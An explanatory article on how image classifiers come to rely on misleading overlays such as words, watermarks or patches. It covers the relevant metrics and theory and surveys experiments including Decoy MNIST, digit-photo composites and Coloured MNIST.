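# Image classifiers and misleading overlays: what happens when text or markers stop matching the label

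## The task: a label, an overlay and a test set that separates them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running pictures that people have labelled through it and adjusting the parameters bit by bit until the outputs agree with the labels. This works well, but training only makes the outputs match the labels, so a network can end up relying on anything in the pictures that goes along with the label, including things the developers never meant it to use.

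The problem is easiest to study when the unintended cue is an overlay, meaning text, a watermark, a patch or a marker on top of the pictured content. The content is the part of the image that the intended label describes, such as a facial expression or a lung. Experimenters add some overlays on purpose, while others, such as a photo agency's watermark, were already in the data.

Suppose every smiling face in a set of photographs has HAPPY written across it, and every face that is not smiling has SAD. This example comes from HappyFaces, a set of test images released by the startup Aligned AI and described in the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. A network trained on such pictures may learn to recognise smiles or to tell the two words apart, and it can score perfectly on those pictures either way.

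### What training minimises, and what an ordinary test misses

The usual training procedure goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write *x* for an image, *y* for its label and θ for the parameters of the network. A loss function ℓ gives a number that is close to zero when the output for *x* matches *y* and that grows as the output gets worse. With *n* labelled images, ERM looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

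θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

This expression does not distinguish the face from the word. Both are pixels in *x*, and both are cues, meaning properties of the image that a classifier can use to predict the label. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that a network trained this way will favour the unintended cue if that cue correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended one.

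Developers check a network by setting aside some labelled images before training and measuring its accuracy on them afterwards. They usually choose these images at random, so that they come from the same distribution as the training images (they are "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). This test catches a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on the overlay. If every smiling face in the collection carries the word HAPPY, so does every smiling face in the test set, and a rule based on the word gives the same answer as a rule based on the mouth for every test image. Collecting more test images of the same sort doesn't help, because the two rules agree on those too. The test can even rank the rules the wrong way round. Some expressions are hard to classify, so a network that classifies by expression might get 95%, while one that classifies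 by the word gets 100%.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for position. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). No i.i.d. test can distinguish these rules. A test with shapes of random size would expose pixel counting but not a rule based on position, so an experimenter has to vary the specific cue they suspect.

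Reading the word fits the labels perfectly, so whether it is a mistake depends on what the labels mean, which is up to the people who assigned them. A cue is spurious if it predicts the label in training but is not what the label means. The HappyFaces post notes that if the developers had wanted a program that extracts text, a classifier that used facial expression would be the one in error. Bell and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the research literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to coincidence or a third variable, but very few of the 65 machine-learning papers they coded first relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers tended to judge a correlation by its relevance to the task, by whether it held up on new data, by whether a human would use it, or by the harm it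 might do. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, as they also note, and developers have limited control over which of them training finds. In the faces example, we take the label to mean the expression.

### Agreeing images and conflict images

Two expressions and two words make four combinations.

| Expression (content) | Word (overlay) | Correct label | Label the word points to | Kind of image |
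|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | HAPPY | smiling | smiling | agreeing |
| Not smiling | SAD | not smiling | not smiling | agreeing |
| Smiling | SAD | smiling | not smiling | conflict |
| Not smiling | HAPPY | not smiling | smiling | conflict |

The overlay and the content point to the same label in an agreeing image and to different labels in a conflict image. Aligned AI calls conflict images "cross type" and calls their share of a dataset the "mix rate".

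Flipping the overlay turns an agreeing image into a conflict image without changing the true label. When SAD is written on a smiling face, "smiling" is still the right answer, but the word now points to the wrong one. This is different from label noise, where a person has attached the wrong label to the picture. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes the same operation more formally in a study of CLIP, a widely used model trained to match pictures with their captions. It gives each image *x* with label *y* a second, typographic label *z* ≠ *y*, and places text describing *z* at a random position on the image.

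If the labelled training data contain no conflict images, word and expression are completely correlated, as they are for the faces above. Including some conflict images makes the correlation incomplete. The standard example of an incomplete correlation is the Waterbirds dataset, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). In its training set, 95% of waterbird pictures have a water background and 5% a land background, and the proportions are reversed for landbirds. A network that used only the background would misclassify one training picture in twenty, so the loss creates at least some pressure to use the bird itself, whereas a complete correlation creates no such pressure.

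### Four ways to change the overlay

An experimenter can remove the overlay, randomise it, reverse it, or add it to images that never had it, and these tests measure slightly different things.

Removing the overlay leaves the classifier with only the face. If it had used only the word, it would now be guessing, and with two equally common classes it would score about 50%. A smaller drop is harder to interpret, because if every training picture had a word on it, some of the drop may come from bare faces being unfamiliar. A good score is ambiguous too, since a network may rely on the word when there is one and use the face when there isn't.

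In a randomised test, every face carries a word, but the word gives no information about the label. The experimenter can toss a coin for each picture, so that the word agrees with the label in about half of the images and conflicts with it in the rest. In a reversed test, the word usually or always points to the wrong label. Of the four tests, this is the hardest for a classifier that depends on the overlay, which can score well below chance.

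Adding an overlay works well for testing classifiers that someone else has trained on ordinary pictures. For example, *SwordBench* (2026) includes images from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) with a transparent word such as "church" laid over them. The word is clearly visible but does not hide the object's structure.

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) ran several of these tests on the same networks, and the scores differed widely. They used chest X-rays and assigned a different watermark symbol to each of five medical findings. In training, about 81% of the X-rays had the symbols that matched their labels, 9% had the wrong symbols and 10% had none. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding above a randomly chosen one without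 it, where 0.5 is chance. The network averaged 0.872 on X-rays with no watermark and 1.000 on those with matching watermarks. With reversed watermarks it fell to 0.001, meaning that it almost always ranked X-rays without the finding above those with it.

With the symbols removed, this network scored 0.872, slightly better than the 0.866 of a second network that Palepu and Beam had trained on unmarked X-rays, so anyone who ran only the removal test would have judged it sound. Presumably the unmarked tenth of the training data was enough for the first network to learn something about the chest as well, which it then used only when no symbol was present. Adding the symbols to the second network's test images barely changed its score (0.866 when they matched the labels, 0.865 when they were reversed). This shows that the first network collapsed because of the correlation between symbols and labels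 in its training data, not because the symbols hid anything the networks needed.

### Measures

Average accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly. It depends heavily on the test set's mix rate, so 90% accuracy alone is little evidence of how overlays affect the classifier.

To measure worst-group accuracy, the experimenter sorts the test images into groups by label and overlay (four groups for the faces), computes the accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. Ye and colleagues call it the most common measure of robustness to spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. They weighted the groups in that average by their shares of the training data. The rarest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or about 1.2%, so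 even total failure on it would lower the average by little more than one point. The test set had equal numbers of each bird on each background, so an unweighted average would have given the rare groups far more influence.

The overlay-following rate is the share of conflict images on which the classifier gives the label the overlay points to. With two classes, it equals the error rate on conflict images, because there is only one wrong answer. It therefore also counts ordinary mistakes. A classifier that ignored the words but misjudged one face in ten would still have an overlay-following rate of 10%. With more classes, experimenters can separate overlay-following from other errors. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports "object accuracy" and "attack accuracy" separately on images with misleading text.

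An overlay might also lower accuracy just by covering part of the image, as when letters across a mouth hide part of the mouth. The neutral-overlay control tests for this by using the same images with an equally large overlay unrelated to any label, such as a meaningless word in the same type. If a classifier scores 95% on bare faces, 90% on faces under a meaningless word and 20% on conflict images, the covering (or the mere presence of lettering) accounts for 5 points of the loss and the misleading word for the other 70.

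Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, used a control of this kind on CLIP. Their images came from the Stroop task, a psychology experiment in which the name of one colour appears in ink of another. CLIP had to pick the ink colour out of ten candidates, and it was right only about 20% of the time when the word and ink conflicted. When the researchers scrambled the letters into nonwords, keeping the font, size, position and ink the same, it was right about 78% of the time. The readable colour word was therefore responsible for most of the failure, but roughly a fifth of the answers were still wrong without it. The researchers also sorted the answers into those that matched the ink, those that followed the text and those that did neither, because accuracy alone would not distinguish the last two.

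### A worked example

Suppose a two-class model labels 95% of agreeing faces correctly and follows the word on 80% of conflict faces. On conflict faces it is therefore right 20% of the time. If *m* is the mix rate of the test set, its average accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − *m*) × 95% + *m* × 20%

The model scores 95% on a test set drawn like the training data, where the overlay and label are completely correlated (*m* = 0). It scores 57.5% on a balanced randomised test (*m* = 0.5) and 20% on a fully reversed one (*m* = 1). With a mix rate of 5%, as in the Waterbirds training data, it would score 91.25%, which few people would find alarming.

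Three imaginary classifiers make useful comparisons.

| Classifier | Test like training | Balanced randomised | Fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 95% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Uses only the word | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Uses only the expression, and does it well | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uses only the expression, and does it badly | 57.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

The model above and a model that ignores words but judges faces poorly both get a randomised score of 57.5%, so they can't be distinguished by that score alone. Separate scores for agreeing and conflict images show the difference, since the gap between them is 75 points for the model above and zero for the model that ignores words.

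The 20% accuracy on conflict images may be an average of two different group accuracies. If the model gets 30% of the smiling faces marked SAD and 10% of the non-smiling faces marked HAPPY right, and the test has equally many of each, its accuracy on conflict images is still 20% and its overlay-following rate is still 80%, but its worst-group accuracy is 10%.

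## Why training can favour the overlay: theory and toy models

In the faces example, the word and the expression fit the labels equally well, so which one a network uses depends on the training procedure. Researchers have studied this mostly in models small enough to solve by hand. These models also predict how a network should behave when an experimenter removes or reverses the overlay.

### What the labels leave open

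D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on new images from the training distribution. In that case, whether a network learns to rely on the word or the face depends on factors unrelated to the label's meaning, such as the network's design or starting parameters.

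They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the cue improves predictions on the training distribution, so the best-scoring classifier has to use it. The faces would be a structural case if some expressions were ambiguous and the word indicated the correct label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that regression has a similar trade-off between reliance on the cue and the loss on ordinary test data.

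Retraining should reproduce a structural failure, but if the training procedure is underspecified, two runs may give classifiers that behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

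Pixelation carries no information about the label, so this experiment doesn't measure reliance on a cue. Their experiment with BERT, a language model, comes closer to doing so. They trained versions with different seeds to judge how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well on the standard test. They then checked whether the versions rated sentences about an occupation as closer to sentences about "a woman" when more women work in it. Across versions, the correlation between these ratings and employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. An overlay test on a single trained network may therefore be a poor guide to how another network trained the same way would behave, so a careful experimenter would train several.

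Even when the problem is underspecified, a training procedure can have a bias strong enough to produce the same outcome every time.

### A linear model

Let *y* = +1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, and represent each picture by two numbers. The content is *x*₁ = *y* and the overlay is *x*₂ = *By*, where *B* > 0 measures how strongly the overlay registers compared with the content. A linear classifier computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and predicts "smiling" if it is positive. The weights (1, 0) use only the content and (0, 1) only the overlay, and both label every training image correctly.

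Developers usually train such a classifier by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the usual loss, and classes that a linear rule can separate, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin solution, as Chidambaram and Ge (2024) note in *For Better or For Worse?* This is the smallest set of weights that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

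minimise *w*₁² + *w*₂² subject to *y*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) ≥ 1 for every image

Under complete correlation, every image gives the same condition, *w*₁ + *Bw*₂ ≥ 1. The shortest vector that satisfies it points along (1, *B*):

(*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, *B*) / (1 + *B*²)

An agreeing image then scores *y*. A conflict image has the overlay −*By*, so it scores

*y*(1 − *B*²) / (1 + *B*²)

For *B* = 3 the weights are (0.1, 0.3) and a conflict image scores −0.8*y*, so the classifier gives the label that matches the word. For *B* = 1/3 the score is +0.8*y*, so it gives the label that matches the face. The two cues are equally reliable in both cases, and only the strength of the overlay differs.

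With *B* = 3, the model's accuracy is 100% on images whose overlay matches the label, 50% on a balanced randomised test and 0% on a fully reversed one. Without the overlay, the score is 0.1*y*, which is small but has the correct sign, so accuracy is 100%. Palepu and Beam's X-ray network showed much the same pattern. It ranked unmarked X-rays well and ranked those with reversed watermarks in almost exactly the reverse order.

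Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In the linear model, both cues predict the label perfectly, and *B* corresponds to availability. Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and photographs, described in the next section, tests a similar situation in real networks.

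The model has no noise and assumes that the face and the word arrive as two separate numbers. In a deep network, *B* can't be determined from the picture alone, because it depends on how the network represents lettering and mouths internally. But the model does suggest an experiment. If the word is faded but stays perfectly correlated with the label, the overlay-following rate should fall.

### One exception, and how a large model can memorise it

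Adding one correctly labelled conflict image to the training set introduces the condition *w*₁ − *Bw*₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are then (1, 0), whatever the value of *B*. This one image is enough to stop the model relying on the overlay, even if there are a million agreeing images. Without a conflict image, the information that the overlay can be wrong has to come from another source, such as the unlabelled images that some training methods use.

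Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, start from the same toy problem and ask why networks still rely on the spurious cue when trained on real datasets such as Waterbirds, which do contain exceptions.

One explanation is that a model with enough spare parameters can memorize the exceptions. We can show this in the linear model by giving every training image a feature of size 3 that no other image has, something like the grain of a photograph. The classifier can then classify a conflict image correctly by using that image's unique feature, and keep using the word for everything else.

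Take *B* = 3, *k* conflict images and so many agreeing images that memorising those is not worthwhile. The agreeing images require *w*₁ = 1 − 3*w*₂. To bring a conflict image up to the required score, the weight on its private feature has to be 2*w*₂. The quantity to minimise is therefore

(1 − 3*w*₂)² + *w*₂² + 4*kw*₂²

which gives *w*₂ = 3/(10 + 4*k*). A new conflict image, whose private feature the classifier has never seen, scores *y*(1 − 6*w*₂).

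| Conflict images in training | Score on those images | Score on a new conflict image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | −0.80*y* |
| 1 | *y* | −0.29*y* |
| 2 | *y* | 0 |
| 3 | *y* | 0.18*y* |
| 10 | *y* | 0.64*y* |

When one training image has an overlay that doesn't match its label, the classifier labels that image correctly but still mislabels every new image whose overlay conflicts with its content. Perfect accuracy on such training images is therefore no evidence that a network uses the content.

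Three exceptions are enough here because the content is noiseless. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analysed a linear model in which the content is a noisy guide to the label and the overlay is a clean one. A classifier that uses the content must then memorise the fixed fraction of training images where noise makes the content misleading, while one that uses the overlay only has to memorise the conflict images. If conflict images are rare enough, the classifier that uses the overlay needs smaller weights, and gradient descent converges to that solution.

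The theorem assumes rather extreme conditions. At most one training image in 2,001 is a conflict image, the overlay is almost free of noise, and the model has a very large number of noise features it can use to memorise images. Under these conditions, the model's error on the worst group is at least two thirds. In a comparable setting, a model with no noise features, trained with extra weight on the rare groups, has a worst-group error below one quarter.

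They found the same pattern on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the label was blond or not blond and the spurious cue was gender. They varied the width of a network and weighted the loss so that each group counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The widest ones fitted every training image and had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. Under standard training, without the reweighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

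If the memorisation account is right, discarding images whose overlay matches the label should help, because a classifier that uses the content then has fewer images to memorise. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, leaving 3.4% of the data, the worst-group error of a large network fell to 15.1%.

### Two kinds of skew

Networks also rely on spurious cues when the object in the picture determines the label, so noisy content can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore studied only tasks where the content predicts the label perfectly, the overlay takes two values, and the overlay is unrelated to the content among images with the same label. They found two ways a linear classifier can still fail.

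They call the first a geometric skew. Because faces with the same label differ from one another, a classifier needs larger weights the more faces it has to separate by content alone. The researchers observed this growth in weights on standard sets of digits and small photographs, and assumed it in their proof. A classifier can then keep its weights smaller by using the overlay for the majority of images, where it matches the label, and learning just enough about the content to handle the few where it conflicts.

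Let *r* be the size of the content weights needed for the conflict images alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With an overlay of strength 1, and leaving out some small correction terms, the maximum-margin weight on the overlay satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w*_overlay ≤ 1/*r* − 1

If conflict images are very rare and *r* = 0.01, the overlay's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the overlay then lowers the score of an agreeing image by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify any image near the required score of 1. If *r* = 0.9, the weight is at most about 0.11.

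The other failure, a statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. It occurs even in the toy problem where one exception corrects the maximum-margin solution. Let *p* be the share of agreeing images. The first steps of gradient descent increase the overlay's weight in proportion to (2*p* − 1)*B*, or 0.9*B* when *p* = 0.95. Later steps reverse this increase slowly, because by then the classifier fits most images and the steps are tiny. The overlay's contribution relative to the content's shrinks only like 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so going from 10,000 steps to 100 million would halve it.

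To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a matching cue and one with an opposing cue. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the opposing copies ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, so they add no geometric skew, yet the networks trained on the duplicated set depended more on the cue. In one version the cue was an overlay, a coloured line across small photographs.

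Both skews should make conflict accuracy worse as the training mix rate falls towards zero, even if every conflict image in the training set is labelled correctly and easy to recognise.

### Gradient starvation

In the linear model, the face keeps some weight even when the word dominates. A deep network may never learn much about the face, and the usual loss function helps to explain why. For two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−*ys*)), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *s* is the score. An image's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(*ys*)), which is 0.5 at the start, when the score is zero, and about 0.007 once the score reaches 5 on the correct side. If the network learns the word quickly, every image whose word matches its label soon gets a high score for the correct class and almost stops influencing the parameters, including those that would have detected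 a smile.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) then proved a version of it. If two features are coupled during training and one is stronger, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters and covers two classes and two features. The toy model behaves the same way. Its weight on the face is 1/(1 + *B*²), which drops from 0.5 at *B* = 1 to 0.1 at *B* = 3.

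They also showed the effect in a small nonlinear network trained to separate two curved clouds of points. The network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation did not make it use the other.

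Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a classifier based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Standard training reached 23.7% test accuracy, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey versions. Because colour was the more predictive cue in training, this is partly a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense.

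A different penalty changed the result on the same data, which does support starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues penalised large output scores instead of large weights, which keeps images from losing their influence so early, and test accuracy rose to 68.4% (with settings tuned on the test distribution). This network had also learned the colour, since it scored 9.4% on blank images with only a reversed colour, the same as the standard network. But it was much less confident on those images, so the shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

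Testing the network on faces without the overlay can help distinguish starvation from dominance, since only a fully starved network should perform at chance.

### Label smoothing and Mixup

A cue's availability depends on its consistency as well as its strength. Chidambaram and Ge show that two popular training techniques, label smoothing and Mixup, favour cues that look the same in every image of a class, even very faint ones. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 95%. Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion.

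Label smoothing can make a classifier ignore the content and rely on the overlay, as a small example shows. Suppose the overlay is faint but constant, *x*₂ = 0.1*y*, while the content *x*₁ is 5*y* for slight smiles and 15*y* for broad ones (and likewise for the other class). The maximum-margin weights are about (0.2, 0.004), so the classifier relies almost entirely on the face and gets conflict images right. With a target of 95%, however, the loss is lowest when every image scores exactly ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 on the correct side, and higher scores increase the loss. Slight and broad smiles can only get equal scores if *w*₁ = 0, so the classifier ignores the face, puts a weight of about 29.4 on the overlay and gets every conflict image wrong.

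The general result covers two-class linear classifiers. Under label smoothing or Mixup, the weight on the varying content shrinks towards zero as the variation in the overlay approaches zero. With ordinary training and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), at least half of the squared weight goes to the content if the content separates the classes better than the overlay does. This is a strong condition, and a large, bright word might well violate it. For deep networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that varied outputs within a class raise the loss, which doesn't establish which cue the network uses.

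They checked the linear result with a single identifying pixel. They rescaled photographs of aeroplanes and cars so that typical values were around 1, then set the red value of the top-left pixel in the training images to +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They did not alter this pixel in the test images. Linear classifiers trained with label smoothing or Mixup had high test error at every setting, and their weights were concentrated on that pixel. Every positive amount of weight decay gave a much lower error. A small neural network behaved similarly on digits with very dark, class-specific background colours, which the researchers swapped between classes for the test.

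These experiments were small, and the researchers kept the background colours dark so that weight decay could succeed. The results still suggest that a stamp with the same pixels in the same place is riskier than a word whose font and position vary. They also suggest that anyone comparing overlay tests should check whether the networks were trained with label smoothing or Mixup.

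## Experiments that plant an overlay in the training data

The linear model suggests that when two cues predict the label equally well, a network will rely on the one that registers more strongly. To check this in real networks, researchers have built training sets in which they choose the overlay and how often it matches the label. Many of the well-known training sets start from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and most date from 2017 to 2022.

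### Grey patches on handwritten digits

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put a grey square of 4 × 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each MNIST picture, which is 28 pixels wide and 28 high. They called the result Decoy MNIST. In the training set, the digit *y* determined the shade of the square:

shade = 255 − 25*y*

The squares' shades are measured from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the training set, the digit 0 came with a white square and the digit 9 with a nearly black one, and each digit's square was 25 levels darker than the previous digit's. In the test set, the shades were random.

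A small network with two hidden layers reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, its training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but its test accuracy fell to 55%.

Covered pixels can't explain the drop in accuracy. The squares hide little, since the corners of an MNIST picture are usually empty. When Ross and colleagues trained the same network with a penalty for sensitivity to the squares, it reached the ordinary 96% on the same randomised test.

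A network that used only the square would be right about 10% of the time, so this one must still have been reading digits to some extent. As a rough illustration, suppose it follows the square on a share *s* of the test images, with 10% accuracy, and reads the digit on the rest with its usual 96% accuracy. Its overall accuracy of 55% then gives 0.1*s* + 0.96(1 − *s*) = 0.55, so *s* ≈ 0.48. A real network may well combine the two cues within a single image. Ross and colleagues suggest that the network did better than chance partly because the rule for the squares is not simple and the digits are not complex. To use the squares, the network has to tell ten shades apart in any of four places.

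They found a more one-sided result with tiny images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every image correctly, but the network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from new random parameters.

Later papers use the name Decoy MNIST for different datasets, so a score on it is hard to interpret without a description of the decoy. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put squares in all four corners, and accuracy fell from 98.7% on ordinary digits to 72.5% when the squares had random shades. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) placed a coloured cue next to the digit and swapped their positions at random. That paper gives the difference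 between datasets as the likely reason its results disagree with an earlier paper's.

### A digit joined to a photograph

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the contrast between the two cues much larger. They took small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten object classes, and joined an MNIST digit to the top of each. Every car had a 0 above it and every truck had a 1, so the digit correlated perfectly with the class. Because the digit sat above the photograph, it wasn't strictly an overlay, but it also couldn't hide any of the content.

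The researchers trained four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on the joined images. They then replaced one half of each image at a time with the same half of another image chosen at random. They again reported AUC, but defined it as the area under a precision-recall curve, which differs from the ranking measure used for the chest X-rays. Random guessing would still score 0.5 when the classes are equally common.

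All four networks scored 1.00 when the photographs were randomised, but only between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were randomised. Two further versions, one with the digits 1 and 4 and one with aeroplanes and ships, gave similar results. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the cars and trucks without the digits, so the photographs were not too hard to classify.

A randomised score at chance doesn't prove that a network ignores the content altogether. The linear model with *B* = 3 also scores at chance, although its weight on the face isn't zero. Changing the content from agreeing to conflicting would lower that model's output score from 1 to 0.8 without changing the predicted label. Randomising the photograph gives stronger evidence because it can reveal such a shift. Shah and colleagues looked for one and found practically none. The networks gave almost the same distribution of output scores, and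 so were about equally confident, whether or not the photograph matched the digit.

They also searched for a single small change to the pixels that would make DenseNet-121 misclassify images in general. In the change they found, 99.3% of the permitted alteration was in the digit.

This looks more like starvation than dominance, although the experiment does not identify the mechanism. Other researchers have since reused the design. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extended it to ten classes by pairing each digit with one CIFAR-10 class. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) again found that a network relied mainly on the digit, and that longer training did not improve its accuracy when the digit no longer matched the class as it had in training.

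### Class numbers blended into photographs

The digit in these images had its own blank background. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) wrote digits directly on the photographs to make networks fail. They wanted to help people who publish pictures but do not want classifiers trained on them. A network that learns to rely on the digits should be of little use on pictures without them.

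Each class in a dataset has an index number. Aeroplanes are class 0 in CIFAR-10, for example, and Pembroke Welsh corgis are class 263 in ImageNet. The researchers wrote this number on every training image in digits from MNIST, choosing new examples of the handwriting each time. If *x* is the original image and *M* is a mask that equals 1 where there is ink and 0 elsewhere, the marked image is

*x*′ = α*M* + (1 − α)*Mx* + (1 − *M*)*x*

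The formula applies to each pixel separately. A pixel with no ink has *M* = 0 and stays as it was. A pixel with ink takes the value α + (1 − α)*x*, a blend of white and its original brightness *x*. At α = 0.5, a pixel of brightness 0.4 becomes 0.7, so the photograph is still visible through the number. At α = 1 the ink is solid white, and at α = 0 there is no watermark.

Evtimov and colleagues trained a network called ResNet-18 on images marked at α = 0.5 and tested it on unmarked ones.

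| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | above 70% | above 50% |
| With class numbers | below 40% | below 30% |

The networks were not tuned for top accuracy, but the training procedure was the same for marked and unmarked data. The CIFAR-10 figures are the best from several learning rates and random seeds, so a typical run on marked images would have done even worse.

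This test removes the watermarks, so some of the drop in performance may come from the networks never having been trained on unmarked images. It doesn't measure how often they would predict the class that a wrong number indicates, but it does show that they learned much less about the objects than they could have. Removing the watermarks hurt Palepu and Beam's X-ray network much less, perhaps because a tenth of its training images had none, whereas every training image here had a number.

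Evtimov and colleagues also tried other cues, some of them much harder for a person to see. One was a fixed pattern of bright dots for each class, which changed on average only 22 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The best accuracy on clean images was again no more than 40%. Randomly cropping, flipping, rotating and changing the brightness of images during training did not help against the dots. It did help against a faint pattern of lighter and darker squares, so the researchers had to make that pattern more visible.

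Chidambaram and Ge's results suggested that a network would be especially likely to rely on a cue with the same pixels in every image. The fixed dots were such a cue, but the handwritten numbers varied from image to image and still did similar damage. Varying a watermark's appearance therefore does not guarantee that a network will not rely on it.

### When colour predicts the label better than shape

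In all the experiments described so far, the planted cue matched the label in every training image. In Coloured MNIST, the cue is the colour of the digit itself, and it does not match the label in many training images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, and Pezeshki and colleagues took the coloured digits for their study of gradient starvation from it.

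The digits 0 to 4 have one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, and each digit is red or green. As in the gradient starvation experiment, a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour matches the resulting label in 80% of one half of the training data, 90% of the other half and 10% of the test data. A classifier that uses only colour therefore labels 85% of the training data correctly, compared with about 75% for one that uses only shape. On the test data, the colour classifier is correct only 10% of the time.

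| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

These are averages over ten runs. The first network did far worse than guessing on the test data, and the result is a popular illustration of how standard training can go wrong. But it provides little evidence about whether networks prefer easy cues, because even a classifier that made the best possible use of both cues would fail on the test data.

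To see why, consider the training images on which colour and shape disagree. Colour is right and shape is wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all training images, while shape is right and colour is wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. When the cues disagree, colour is therefore right almost twice as often as shape. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the classifier uses. The most accurate rule for new images from the training distribution is to always follow colour, and this rule has 10% accuracy on the test images.

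The real network departed from this rule a little. Its training accuracy was above 85%, which suggests that it had memorised some exceptions, and its test accuracy was above 10%, so it must sometimes have used shape.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a network also relies on an easier cue when that cue is less reliable, using lists of 50 numbers in place of images. A single cut-off on the first number gave the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly but was harder to learn from, because the class alternated across seven bands of values. Networks trained on those 49 alone reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained on all 50 reached only about 95%, and fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the first number.

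The networks lost five points of accuracy on ordinary test data by relying on the simpler cue, and a search over several training settings did not fix this. The inputs are artificial and the difference in difficulty is extreme, so the result is not enough to predict the same for faces and words. It is still better evidence than Coloured MNIST that networks tend to rely on easy cues.

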